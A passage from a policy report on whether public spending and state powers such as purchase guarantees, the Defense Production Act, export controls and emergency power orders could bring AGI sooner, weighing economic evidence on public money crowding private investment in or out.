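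South Korea also bears more of the risk. Its central bank has warned that the economy is becoming too dependent on chips and that an AI downturn would do more damage as a result. If the new Korean plants open during a memory glut, their owners and the Korean economy will bear much of the loss, and American AI developers will be able to buy cheap memory.

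## Whether public money adds to private investment or replaces it

Economists have argued for decades over whether public money draws in private investment (crowding in) or replaces it (crowding out). The answer seems to depend mostly on whether the recipient could have paid for the work itself, and the largest AI companies usually could. By late October 2026 Nvidia had promised to buy $390 billion of components and factory capacity from its suppliers, more than seven times the entire CHIPS Act appropriation. Contracts of this size suggest that private buyers now avoid fewer risks, which weakens one of the better arguments for public money, that a government could carry the risks they avoid.

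### How public money adds or replaces

*Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) describes a firm that ranks its possible research projects by expected return and funds them in that order until the next project would earn less than the cost of funding it. The firm's own profits are its cheapest source of funding, and the cost rises once it has to borrow or sell shares.

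Suppose a firm can raise money at 10% and has four possible projects that would each cost $100 million, with expected returns of 30%, 20%, 12% and 8%. It will fund the first three. If a government pays for the 12% project, the firm saves $100 million and nobody does any extra research. A grant for the 8% project would add $100 million of research. If the firm had only $200 million and could not raise more, a grant for the 12% project would also add $100 million of research.

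Officials often prefer the 12% project. David and colleagues point out that agencies want a high success rate, and that companies lobby hardest for subsidies for projects that will make them money.

Public money can also change the returns on the listed projects. Publicly funded research may produce knowledge, test equipment and trained people that raise the 8% project's return to 12%, and a government contract may lead a company to expect more orders. But a company that loses the contract may stop competing with the winner in that field, and the winner may stop paying for research it would otherwise have funded itself to compete for government work.

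A government can share a project's risk without paying for the project. If it promises to cover part of any loss, a firm that has the money but fears losing it may go ahead.

Competition for credit probably matters little. Another $100 billion a year of federal borrowing is about 0.3% of US GDP and small next to what the government already borrows, so it shouldn't raise interest rates much. Competition would matter more if the government asked private companies to borrow for its data centres, since some banks were already close to their limits for lending to technology firms. Public orders can also displace private ones by raising chip prices, and this displacement is a bigger problem for AI than any effect on interest rates.

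### What the older studies found

David and colleagues reviewed 33 sets of results from about 35 years of research. A third of them showed public research money replacing private money on balance.

| Level of the data | US data | Other countries | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single firms or parts of firms | 7 of 12 | 2 of 7 | 9 of 19 |
| Industries or whole economies | 2 of 9 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 14 |
| All levels | 9 of 21 | 2 of 12 | 11 of 33 |

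Results for whole industries and countries are more favourable to public money than results for individual firms, but they probably overstate its effect. A promising technology attracts both public and private money, so the two rise together even if neither causes the other. Goolsbee found that public budgets also push up researchers' pay, which raises private research spending even when companies do no more research. The firm-level results avoid some of these problems, and nearly half of them show public money replacing private investment.

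Most of the dollar effects that David and colleagues report are modest. Lichtenberg found that an extra public dollar reduced private research in US industries by 8 cents. Levy and Terleckyj found that it increased private research by 27 cents across the US economy between 1949 and 1981, and Levin and Reiss found an increase of 7 to 74 cents across industries. By these estimates, a public dollar leads to between $0.92 and $1.74 of total research, before allowing for higher pay.

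A fall in private research spending isn't always a loss. Irwin and Klenow found that members of Sematech, a government-supported consortium of US chipmakers, cut their own research spending. They thought this was because the companies no longer needed to duplicate each other's work. A project that pooled the work of AI developers could likewise reduce their total spending without slowing them down.

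David and colleagues do not average the results because the programmes, industries and periods differ too much. They also call for policy experiments, which governments have rarely run since.

### Grants to small companies

The Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme requires large US agencies to reserve part of their research budgets for small companies. A company can win a small Phase I award for early work and then apply for a larger Phase II award to develop the result. Two economists who studied the programme reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

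Wallsten, in *The R&D Boondoggle*, collected data on 513 companies that had applied for Phase II awards between 1990 and 1992, including some that won nothing. Companies that do a lot of research win more awards, so simply comparing winners with other applicants would wrongly attribute to the programme research that the winners were already doing. To avoid this, Wallsten used the size of each agency's SBIR budget, which affects how many awards its applicants can win but shouldn't affect how inventive they are. For each award, worth about $500,000, a company's own research spending fell by about $530,000.

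That amounts to complete crowding out. However, only publicly traded companies had to disclose their research spending, so the result rests on 81 observations. Wallsten's statistics imply a 95% range of roughly 15 cents to $2 of lost private research per public dollar. This is fairly good evidence that the awards replaced some private money, though the amount is very uncertain.

Howell's *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014) uses a much larger sample of 7,436 companies that applied to the Energy Department's part of the programme. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, about ten on average, without knowing how many would win. A separate office then set the number of awards, usually one or two. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should be very similar, so any sharp difference between them afterwards is probably due to the award.

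An earlier version of *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) found that a $150,000 Phase I award raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%. The published version also finds that the award roughly doubled the chance of venture capital. The National Academies, reviewing that version, report that winners' patents rose by at least 30% when weighted by how often later patents cited them.

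The two economists disagree less than it first appears. Wallsten studied Phase II awards, and Howell also found little or no effect from those. Howell measured venture capital, patents and revenue, whereas Wallsten measured companies' own research budgets. Wallsten's research figures come from companies that could already sell shares to the public, while Howell found the largest effect among the youngest companies, which had the most trouble raising money.

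In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell adds that awards do seem to replace private money at larger companies that win many of them. Such repeat winners were common in Wallsten's data, where 61 of the 513 companies had each won more than ten awards in three years.

Howell argues that a grant shouldn't change how much a company invests in research if the company can pay for the research itself. Alphabet and Microsoft fit that description fairly well. The companies that benefited in her study were much more like an unknown start-up with an untested chip design. However, a $150,000 grant like theirs would pay for only about two minutes of Anthropic's computing.

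NBER reports that tax credits for angel investors (individuals who put their own money into start-ups) increased the number of angel investments by about 18% without producing more high-tech companies or jobs. Investors who hope for an enormous return don't pay much attention to a modest saving. One told the researchers, "I'm more focused on the big win than offsetting a loss." Companies that expect AGI to be worth trillions would probably pay little attention to a small subsidy too.

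### Defence research and the Second World War

Studies of military research are more encouraging. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) found that a 10% rise in public research money led to a rise of about 5–6% in private research, using data on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on companies in France. Governments may give more money to industries that are already growing, which would make the money look more effective than it is. To avoid this problem, the paper used changes in each industry's funding that could be predicted from defence research, since military budgets depend mainly on wars and politics.

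Pallante, Russo and Roventini estimated a smaller effect. They studied US states between 1968 and 2017 and found that 10% more military research funding brought 1.1–1.4% more private research, according to *Fact of the Week* (2021) from ITIF, a Washington think tank.

These percentages can't simply carry over to AI, because public money is such a small share of the total that the results aren't believable. In an industry with $20 billion of public research and $100 billion of private research, the estimate by Moretti and colleagues means that an extra $2 billion of public money brings in $5–6 billion of private money. With $5 billion for the Genesis Mission and $730 billion for the four largest technology companies, the same percentages would mean that an extra $0.5 billion for Genesis brings in around $40 billion of private investment. Even the smaller estimate would mean $8–10 billion.

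Crowding in of this kind makes more sense where the government is a major customer. An aerospace company may fund extra research itself because it hopes to sell the resulting aircraft to the air force. AI developers sell mostly to businesses and consumers, so they can infer much less about future demand from a federal research contract.

The Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran American war research from 1941, is a closer match for a national AGI project in size and purpose. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-started*, used data on all the inventions the office funded and found that the money helped create local clusters of technology companies, with more start-ups and jobs, and that these effects lasted until at least the 1970s. NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* also describes a surge of patents during the war.

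This is probably the best evidence that a very large public programme can draw private money into a field. But part of the wartime programme's effect was to turn American invention permanently towards the technologies it funded, and private investors have already turned towards AI without such a push. Much of the benefit also came in the decades after the war, so an AI programme could have the same long-run success and still do little to bring AGI forward by a few years.

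### Why memory makers build in stages

A company with ample capital may still be unwilling to take some risks. SK hynix had an operating loss of 7.73 trillion won in the 2023 memory downturn, according to TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox*, an opinion piece by the technology chief of the financial firm EXANTE. In one quarter of 2026 it earned more than ten times that amount. It could easily absorb another loss that size, but a glut after a much bigger building boom might cost it far more.

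Memory makers have to commit to a plant years before they know what its output will be worth. By the time it opens, AI models may run on less memory, or new chips may use a different kind. According to TechRadar, the makers are therefore expanding in stages and seem less certain about demand than the AI industry's largest projections suggest.

Memory makers may also be building slowly to keep prices high. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have about 90% of the DRAM market, and all three earn more while memory is scarce. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of their restraint comes from this motive and how much from fear of a glut. A government guarantee would reduce the fear, but a company that profits from the shortage would still have little reason to build faster.

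### What a public guarantee could do

Suppose a memory plant costs $20 billion. Over its life it would earn $40 billion after running costs if demand stays strong, but only $5 billion if there is a glut. The maker thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. On average the plant would make a profit of $2.5 billion, but the board may refuse to risk losing $15 billion.

The government could give the maker a grant of $6 billion. Alternatively, it could guarantee purchases at a price that brings the plant's earnings up to $17 billion in a glut. The sums are invented, but they show how differently the two kinds of support work:

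| | No public money | Grant | Purchase guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's profit if demand stays strong | $20 billion | $26 billion | $20 billion |
| Maker's loss in a glut | $15 billion | $9 billion | $3 billion |
| Public cost if demand stays strong | None | $6 billion | None |
| Public cost in a glut | None | $6 billion | $12 billion |

The grant and the guarantee have the same average cost to the public, $6 billion, but the guarantee removes twice as much of the chipmaker's possible loss. It also adds no orders to today's market, so it doesn't raise the price of existing chips. The chipmaker would still have to compete for construction workers and lithography machines. If it would have built the plant without help, the government gets nothing for agreeing to cover the chipmaker's losses.

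Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines, is the usual model for such a promise. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only after regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. It paid other companies for production while trials were still under way. It also paid about $628 million to reserve and expand capacity at Emergent BioSolutions, a contract manufacturer. In early 2021 a mix-up at Emergent's Baltimore plant, which was part of that capacity, ruined about 15 million doses.

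The vaccine programme worked well partly because the main risk was that a vaccine would fail its trials, leaving the company with unusable doses. Chipmakers know that today's memory works and that customers want it, but they worry that demand will fall several years from now. Vaccine makers could also convert existing plants within months, while a new chip plant takes years. A public guarantee for memory would therefore have to last much longer than the vaccine guarantees, and it would not increase output as sharply in the first year.

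In the opinion piece *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist Sebastien Laye proposes that the government set goals and tests, fund a few ambitious projects and coordinate computing power. He is certain that, with the right coordination, this would produce within a year an AI system able to compress ten years of AI research into one. He gives little argument for that timeline, and his proposal is mostly about coordination and research, not guarantees for chip plants.

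A government could also pay for spare capacity, for example by paying a chipmaker to build a clean room early and leave it empty until there is demand. This could save a year or more later, but empty rooms would do little good before 2029, because ASML's lithography machines will probably stay scarce until then. A promise to buy extra machines from ASML for later delivery might help more, if ASML is expanding slowly partly out of caution.

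### What private buyers already guarantee

Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The latest quarter added $111 billion, which Nvidia attributed mainly to multiyear agreements to buy memory. Colette Kress, its finance chief and interim chief executive, suggested that Nvidia could give suppliers advance payments or other financial help so that they expand sooner.

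Other buyers have made similar promises. Micron has 26 long-term agreements, and SK hynix has long-term contracts and the reported offers from customers to finance its new production lines. These offers suggest that private companies are willing to carry the risk of new plants. A state that offered the same thing in 2027 would mostly compete with them.

Nvidia also carries some price risk. Components have become more expensive since customers placed their orders, but Nvidia is keeping to the agreed prices, so it expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to 71–72% in the following quarter.

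These contracts end too soon. A plant that a chipmaker approved in December 2026 would probably reach full output between late 2028 and late 2030, after most of Nvidia's commitments have expired.

| When Nvidia expects to take delivery | Amount | Would a plant approved in December 2026 be at full output? |
|---|---|---|
| To late January 2027 | $69 billion | No |
| February 2027 to January 2028 | $203 billion | No |
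| February 2028 to January 2029 | $92 billion | Only at the very end, if it is quick |
| After January 2029 | $26 billion | Probably, for at least part of the time |

Only about 7% of the $390 billion falls in the period when such a plant could be fully running. That share understates private support for new plants, because Nvidia will surely sign more contracts for 2029 and 2030 as those years get closer. SK hynix's signed and pending deals already run through 2029. But a plant that opens in 2029 has to earn most of its money in the 2030s, and hardly anyone has promised to buy memory in those years.

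The contracts may also be least reliable in a slump, when suppliers would most need them. Besides its $390 billion of supply commitments, Nvidia has guaranteed up to $118 billion for others, including $105 billion for the Ohio data centre that OpenAI will use, and has made $32 billion of agreements with smaller cloud companies. Together these come to $540 billion, about two years of Nvidia's profit at the latest rate. If demand for AI collapsed, Nvidia might have to pay for parts it couldn't sell while also covering its customers' debts. It could probably survive a moderate slump, but suppliers have some reason to worry about a severe one.

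A state's promise would not depend on AI's success in this way. Public money might therefore be most useful as insurance on top of private contracts. For instance, the government could guarantee a low minimum price for memory from 2030 to 2035, or take over part of a contract if the buyer went bankrupt. It could limit the offer to plants that companies had not yet announced, although this would give them a reason to delay announcements. It should also settle any claims in cash, since memory bought in a glut could be out of date before anyone needed it.

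Such insurance might cost little if the boom continued, but it would add almost no chips in 2027 or 2028. A guarantee cannot shorten the time it takes to build a plant, so supply would increase only in the 2030s.

### Research with no near-term profit

Public money is more likely to add to private investment where companies see no profit soon. Cohen et al. (2026) say the Energy Department's small-business grants support technologies with few private investors, high technical uncertainty and long development times. They report evidence that these grants produced inventions directly and also helped other companies.

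David and colleagues report a study by Toole that compared public and private research spending in seven areas of medicine over 15 years. When the accumulated stock of public basic research was 10% larger, drug companies spent about 5% more on their own research six to eight years later.

Private money doesn't always make up for lost public money. Howell and colleagues followed researchers at 22 US universities whose fields lost federal funding, according to NBER. The cuts nearly halved a researcher's chance of founding a high-tech start-up and reduced publications, particularly in basic research, but doubled the chance of being named as an inventor on a patent. This was partly because researchers turned to companies for money, and companies tend to keep the results for themselves.

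How an agency asks for ideas also affects what it gets. When the US Air Force ran competitions on narrow subjects, such as a replacement for the silver paint on aircraft, winning had no measurable effect on a company's inventions or its chance of raising venture capital. When the Air Force let companies propose anything it might need, winners did better on both. An AI programme with a fixed list of topics could pay for work that matters little, even if companies would not have done it otherwise.

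In AI, the research most likely to need public money is safety research that doesn't improve a product and technical approaches that the large developers have given up on. But this research may not help a government that wants AGI sooner, because companies already pay for nearly everything they expect to speed it up. They can be wrong, and an approach they neglected could turn out to be important. Even a success, though, might take the six to eight years that Toole found in medicine, or longer.

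### If private investment falls

The case for public money would be much stronger in a slump. Howell found that grants had a larger effect when venture capital was scarcer and when investors valued clean-energy companies less. Mansfield and Switzer interviewed research managers at 25 firms about energy technology and found that cutting federal money affected the firms' own research spending more than adding it did. An extra dollar increased that spending by only 6 cents, but taking a dollar away reduced it by 44 cents over three years, according to David and colleagues.

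Memory makers cut production in the 2023 downturn. If they did so again, they could restart idle lines within months to fill public orders. Supply elasticity might then be closer to 3 than to the 0.2 of 2026, so most of an extra dollar would buy more chips rather than raise prices.

If the four big technology companies cut their investment by a quarter, they would invest about $180 billion less a year. A programme the size of the Manhattan Project at its peak would replace about two-thirds of that. A government would do better to support developers and suppliers that could no longer raise money than to spread its funds evenly, because Alphabet and Amazon could probably still pay for whatever they wanted. But rescuing a weak developer would add little if a stronger one was ready to take over its chips.

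The effect of public money would depend largely on why private investment had fallen. If banks and investors had withdrawn because of trouble elsewhere in the economy, public loans could keep useful projects going until private funding returned. If customers had found AI products disappointing, the government would be paying for data centres that the companies no longer wanted. That might still make sense for a state that cared about AGI for military reasons, but private investors would be unlikely to follow.

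A rescue would also have to be quick. The first large CHIPS Act awards came 27 months after the law passed, and a downturn might be over by then. Congress could avoid most of that delay by authorizing a rescue in advance, with a clear trigger such as a large fall in chip orders. But lenders and suppliers would then start to count on the rescue before any slump, and some would take risks they had refused before. This would speed up building at no immediate public cost, but taxpayers would owe more if the boom ended.

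## What a state can do besides spend

A government can change who gets scarce chips and electricity, or how long developers wait for permission to build, without spending much. Some of these measures take effect within weeks, while a subsidised chip factory takes years. But several only move supplies from one user to another. Washington also has little direct control over memory and leading-edge logic chips, because South Korean and Taiwanese companies make most of them.

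The table sorts the powers by whether they move an input to another user, remove a legal delay or open a new source. The timings are rough estimates.

| Effect | Power | Legal basis | What it eases | How soon | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | Priority orders | Defense Production Act | Shortages of American-made equipment | Weeks to months | Customers further back in the queue |
| Move | Export controls | Export Control Reform Act | Shortages of chips and memory | Weeks to months | Foreign buyers |
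| Move | Pooled computing | Defense Production Act | Limits on the largest training run | About a year | Developers' own projects and customers |
| Remove delay | Permit exemptions and federal land | Environmental and public-land law | Waits for sites | Months to years | Neighbours and other users of the land |
| Remove delay | Emergency power orders | Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Electricity shortages at peak hours | Days | Electricity customers and people near the plants |
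| Remove delay | Grid-connection rules | Federal Power Act | Connection queues | A year or more | Other grid users, if they share the cost |
| Open source | More visas | Immigration law | Shortages of researchers | Months | Employers abroad |
| Open source | Deals with chip-making allies | Trade agreements | Shortages of chips and memory | Years, if they need new plants | Countries that lose a planned plant |
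| Open source | Lower tariffs | Trade law | Costs of imported equipment | Weeks | Domestic manufacturers |

### Priority orders

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept a federal contract and fill it before other orders, if he thinks national defence needs it. The company then passes the priority on to its suppliers. The president must also find that the material is scarce and essential, and that the government could not otherwise get it without seriously disrupting civilian buyers, according to *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress.

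These orders would probably work best for equipment that companies make in the United States, such as gas turbines. Berg and Ho estimate that a national AI project would need 7.4 GW, more than New York City uses on average, and suggest using the Act to get its power equipment first. GE Vernova plans to make 30 GW of turbines a year by 2030. At that rate, a 7.4 GW order would take about a quarter of a year's output and delay the customers behind it by up to three months. The project might get its turbines several years sooner, since GE Vernova is already selling delivery slots for 2032. The gain for AI as a whole would be smaller, because many of the delayed customers are also building data centres.

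Berg and Ho also think the Act would let a project requisition electricity from nearby power plants. This is doubtful, because Congress let the Act's original requisition power lapse in the 1950s. The remaining parts cover priority orders, financial incentives and general provisions.

The Act is much weaker for chips. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a power over domestic industry, so an order would probably have little force at TSMC's plants in Taiwan or SK hynix's in South Korea. The government could instead give the order to Nvidia, which is American and decides who gets its finished chips. A national project could then get chips quickly, but nearly all of them would otherwise have gone to other AI developers. An order to TSMC's first Arizona plant could shift wafers from Apple's chips to AI chips, but these would still need memory, most of which comes from South Korea.

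It is unclear whether the president can still issue new priority orders, because most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the administration was still directing the Act's money to energy projects three weeks later. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) describes a plan to spend more of it on fuel refining. But money from before the deadline might remain available even if the power to give orders has lapsed. When the Act lapsed in the autumn of 2025, agencies could not issue new priority contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. An earlier lapse, which Taxpayers for Common Sense dates from October 1990 to August 1991, covered the whole Gulf War.

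A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 for a bill that would renew the Act until 2031. The bill would allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That might not restrict a president much, since Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day back in office.

The Act also allows loans, subsidies and purchase commitments. In April 2026 Trump authorised these for grid equipment and four other parts of the energy industry, according to Mondaq's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action*. These are forms of public spending and face the same shortages as any other.

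### The Manhattan Project's silver

The Manhattan Project could use the top wartime priority rating, AAA, to get its orders filled first. It also needed metal to wind the electromagnets that separated uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The war had made copper scarce, so the Treasury lent the project silver, which conducts electricity even better. Published totals differ, but the loan was well over 10,000 tons, and the Treasury got nearly all of it back.

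The priority rating took materials from other war work, but the silver had been lying in a vault, so borrowing it took very little from the rest of the war effort. A government that wants more computing should look for similar stocks that nobody is using. The 700,000 finished H200 chips that Nvidia held at the end of 2025 may have been such a stock. If Nvidia was holding them until it had permission to ship them to China, a quick refusal might have sent some of them to American data centres instead.

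### Export controls

The United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers that month. That was about 8% of the year's HBM market, so the buyers were probably stocking up before the rules took effect. Chinese purchases then collapsed as American demand rose.

If the four big US chip designers' share of the HBM market had stayed at its 2024 level, they would have bought far less memory in 2025:

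at the 2024 share: 0.66 × $35 billion = $23.1 billion

at the 2025 share: 0.90 × $35 billion = $31.5 billion

The increase in share gave the American companies about 36% more memory than they would otherwise have had. Export controls can't explain all of that gain, because the companies were ordering much more and would have outbid some Chinese buyers anyway. But even if the controls caused only a quarter of it, that memory would be worth about $2 billion, and the controls cost the federal budget almost nothing.

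Washington can't repeat this gain, because the four designers were already buying nearly all the HBM by the end of 2025. The effect on AGI's arrival is also less certain than the effect on memory supplies. American developers gained the memory that Chinese developers lost, so AGI comes sooner only if the Americans were closer to it or used the memory better. Chessen and Martell think China can partly make up for the controls with large numbers of older chips, more efficient use of them and more data.

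### Pooling several developers' computing

Rival companies that pooled their computing could face antitrust lawsuits. The Defense Production Act offers them protection through voluntary agreements, in which companies cooperate under government supervision for national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the section on these agreements among the provisions that do not expire with the rest of the Act.

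Trump used this power for munitions makers in June 2026. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reports that the agreements took nine months to prepare and let the companies work together in ways that might otherwise be anti-competitive. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that officials wanted companies to help solve supply problems that the war with Iran had made more urgent. Similar agreements would probably take longer for AI, because sharing the computers on which a company's future depends is much harder than sharing advice about supply chains.

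Developers would also have to agree to take part. The government could pressure them with priority orders for computing services, since the Act covers services as well as goods. This would leave cloud customers, including some AI developers, with less computing. Seizing the companies would be much harder. In 1952 the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's takeover of steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it.

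A legal agreement wouldn't turn scattered data centres into one computer, either. Google and Amazon use their own chip designs, and a single training run works best on chips with fast connections between them. At first, the project might therefore gain more from running many experiments in parallel than from one very large training run. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, equivalent to about a year of progress in scaling.

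### Permits, land and grid connections

The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), an order Trump issued in July, aims to speed up federal permits. Faster federal reviews help projects that need federal permission, for example because they cross public land or affect protected wetlands. They don't remove state air-quality rules or county zoning decisions, which can hold up the same site. Faster reviews also make it harder for neighbours to object, and some may take their objections to local officials or the courts.

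Building on federal land avoids some of these local disputes. In the summer of 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge. The Manhattan Project forced people from their homes at Oak Ridge, but a new data centre could use land the government already owns. It would still need turbines, transformers and a grid connection, so using federal land might save little time if those arrive late.

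The federal government has also tried to speed up grid connections. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, to write rules for connecting large users to transmission lines. In December FERC ordered PJM, the largest US grid operator, to set clearer rules for data centres built next to power plants. Neither step could have ended the Texas pause, because FERC has little authority over the state's main grid.

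### Emergency orders to power plants

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act allows the Energy Department to order power plants to run, or parts of the grid to connect temporarily, during a war or an electricity emergency. Congress passed it in 1935. Twenty-two of its 29 known uses before 2000 were connected with the Second World War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026). The orders can override environmental limits, but only for the hours needed.

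The department now uses this power far more often. National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* counts 21 orders from 1977 to 2024 and 61 in the last two years. Many responded to heat waves or storms, but others kept old power plants open. In May 2025, the department ordered the owner of a 1.56 GW coal plant in Michigan to keep it available, a week before it was due to close.

In July 2025 the department projected how far supply might fall short by 2030. In the scenario with more plant retirements, the grid would be short of power for 817 hours a year, up from about 8. With fewer retirements, it would be short for about 270 hours. The Congressional Research Service explains that the department did not expect grid operators to let this happen. The figures measured data-centre growth that the grid could not serve.

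In September 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the department in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*. It held that section 202(c) is a last resort for risks that need immediate federal action. State officials and the regional grid operator had approved both the Michigan plant's closure and the replacements for its power. The court said that states decide which plants to build or close, so the department can't use emergency orders as a long-term supply plan for AI.

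The law firm Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026) says the ruling could expose more than 40 similar orders and extensions to challenge. Two bills in Congress would narrow the power further. But the court took almost 16 months to strike down the first Michigan order. By then the order had expired, and the department had kept the plant open by issuing new ones. A government that expected AGI within a year or two might accept the risk of losing in court later. Its powers might also be wider in a war, which the statute treats separately from other emergencies.

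Electricity customers may pay for these orders. The Sierra Club, one of the groups that sued, puts the cost of keeping seven plants open at more than $547 million, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Appellate Court Kills Trump Bid*. That is about a ninth of the yearly cost of leaving a 1 GW AI data centre idle, so the orders would cost far less than they saved if they let even one such site start a year earlier. There is little sign that they have. A plant that stays open adds to the grid's supply, but a data centre still needs lines, transformers and approval to connect.

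Calling on backup generators may be a better use of this power. Data centres and other large users already own many generators that, like the Treasury's silver, mostly stand idle, because they run only in blackouts. In January 2026 the Department of Energy let PJM call on them as a last resort. The department said in its order that tens of gigawatts of backup generation had remained largely untapped (*Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026).

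If grid operators could count on such generators during the few most difficult hours of the year, they could connect more data centres without waiting for new power plants. Duke University's estimate that the grid has room for another 76 GW of demand depends on users cutting their demand in those same hours. However, many of the generators burn diesel and pollute the air nearby, and nobody seems to know how many have run under the orders. The court's ruling also makes it risky to plan years of growth around an emergency authority.

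### New sources and trade barriers

Looser visa rules could, within months, bring in researchers from countries without a frontier developer. New chip supplies usually take longer because they require new plants. A trade deal like the one with Taiwan adds to the world's chip supply only if TSMC builds more in total, not just more in Arizona. The United States might gain more by persuading South Korea to share the cost of insuring new memory plants against a glut. South Korea would benefit from the extra factories, and its companies already know how to run them.

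Tariffs have the opposite effect. A 25% US tariff on the roughly $25 billion of chips and other hardware in a 1 GW data centre would add over $6 billion to the cost of the site if the buyer paid all of it. Suppliers with very high margins could absorb some of the tariff, but while chips are scarce they can sell to data centres in other countries instead. The tariff would then move computing out of the United States without increasing the total.

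Security rules can have a similar effect on grid equipment. In August 2026 Trump authorised the Energy Department to block foreign-made equipment that it considers a security risk, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026). The order doesn't ban all foreign equipment, and in the autumn the department was still deciding what to cover. Buyers wait four or five years for some transformers, so excluding even a few suppliers could delay data centres.

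Security is a serious reason to accept some of that delay. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) warns that China could use components it makes for American data centres to spy on or sabotage them, and says that moving production to the United States would take years.

### Secrecy and a single project

Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists and concluded that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. They want much stronger security, but they report that a large fraction of these developers' researchers are Chinese nationals, and US security clearances normally go only to citizens. If a quarter (an invented figure) of the 5,000–11,000 frontier-capable researchers at the five largest developers could not join a secret project, about 3,800–8,300 would remain, and some of those might refuse to do military work.

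A project could limit the loss by requiring clearances only for its most sensitive work. The Manhattan Project employed many foreign-born scientists, including Enrico Fermi, who came from Italy, then an enemy country. It also employed Klaus Fuchs, a refugee from Germany who passed the project's secrets to the Soviet Union.

Secrecy also conflicts with pooling. Pooling is quick because it uses existing data centres, but Harris and Harris say a national project needs a new one with security built in from the start. A former OpenAI researcher told them he suspected, though he admitted he was guessing, that the company neglected security because improving it would mean falling behind rivals. Most security measures do take staff time. Harris and Harris reply that a lead is worthless if China can steal it. This is a good argument about which country gets AGI first but a weaker one about when AGI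 arrives, because stolen methods could help a Chinese developer get there sooner.

Chessen and Martell object to a secret, centralised project because it would concentrate power and make the public more suspicious of AI. They compare AI to nuclear power, which lost public trust partly because of its association with weapons, although they count only 11 deaths from nuclear power in the United States in 70 years. Local opposition is already delaying data centres, so a loss of trust could slow AI as well as harm democracy.

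A merged project also loses the benefit of competition between managers. Developers differ in how well they choose experiments, fix failed training runs and promote people. With five competing developers, the best-run one can pull ahead, but a single project might be run no better than average.

As a rough estimate, suppose about two-thirds of developers are within a factor of two of the typical one in how much progress they get from the same computing. If these differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the best of five developers would typically be about 2.2 times as efficient as the typical one. A merged project with average management and four to five times the computing would still be ahead of that developer by a factor of about two. The gain from pooling would disappear only if the spread were a factor of three or four instead of two.

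The merged project could do better than this if it kept the best developer's managers. It could also do worse than average, because government oversight adds paperwork and the project would no longer have rivals to learn from. The calculation suggests that pooling would probably speed up a very large training run, but it is a weaker guide to research, where a wrong choice of approach can waste any amount of computing.

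### Using the same powers to slow AI

A government could use many of these powers to slow AI. During a heat wave in 2026, the Energy Department let PJM reduce the electricity that data centres take from the grid, according to E&E News' *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts*. PJM planned to make data centres with backup generators switch to them, so most of those data centres could probably keep their chips running. A site without enough backup power would have had to slow down. On 12 October, the department issued PJM another emergency order covering backup generators, according to the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026).

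A state could use priority orders to send turbines to hospitals or military bases before data centres. Export controls could keep finished chips in warehouses, and officials could refuse federal land or permits. Rival developers might also be able to make a voluntary agreement to limit their training runs without breaking antitrust law, if the government approved it.

Slowing AI with these powers may be easier than speeding it up. A data centre needs all its permits and components, so the lack of a single permit or electrical transformer can stop it from opening. The shortages that limit what public money can buy would also make it hard for developers to replace supplies that a government took away.

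## How much sooner more compute and more researchers would bring AGI

The compute behind the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, 10% more compute puts a developer about 25 days ahead of schedule, and twice as much puts it six months ahead. AGI comes sooner by the same amount only if compute alone determines when it arrives. Too few researchers, slow tests or safety failures can delay a developer that has plenty of chips.

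### From extra compute to days

If compute grows by a factor G every year anyway, and a programme multiplies it by k, developers reach any given level of compute earlier by:

years gained = ln k ÷ ln G

where ln is the natural logarithm. With G = 4, compute doubles every six months, so a developer that gets twice the compute today has what it would otherwise have had in six months. The same doubling gains more time when growth is slower, because the developer would have taken longer to get there without help.

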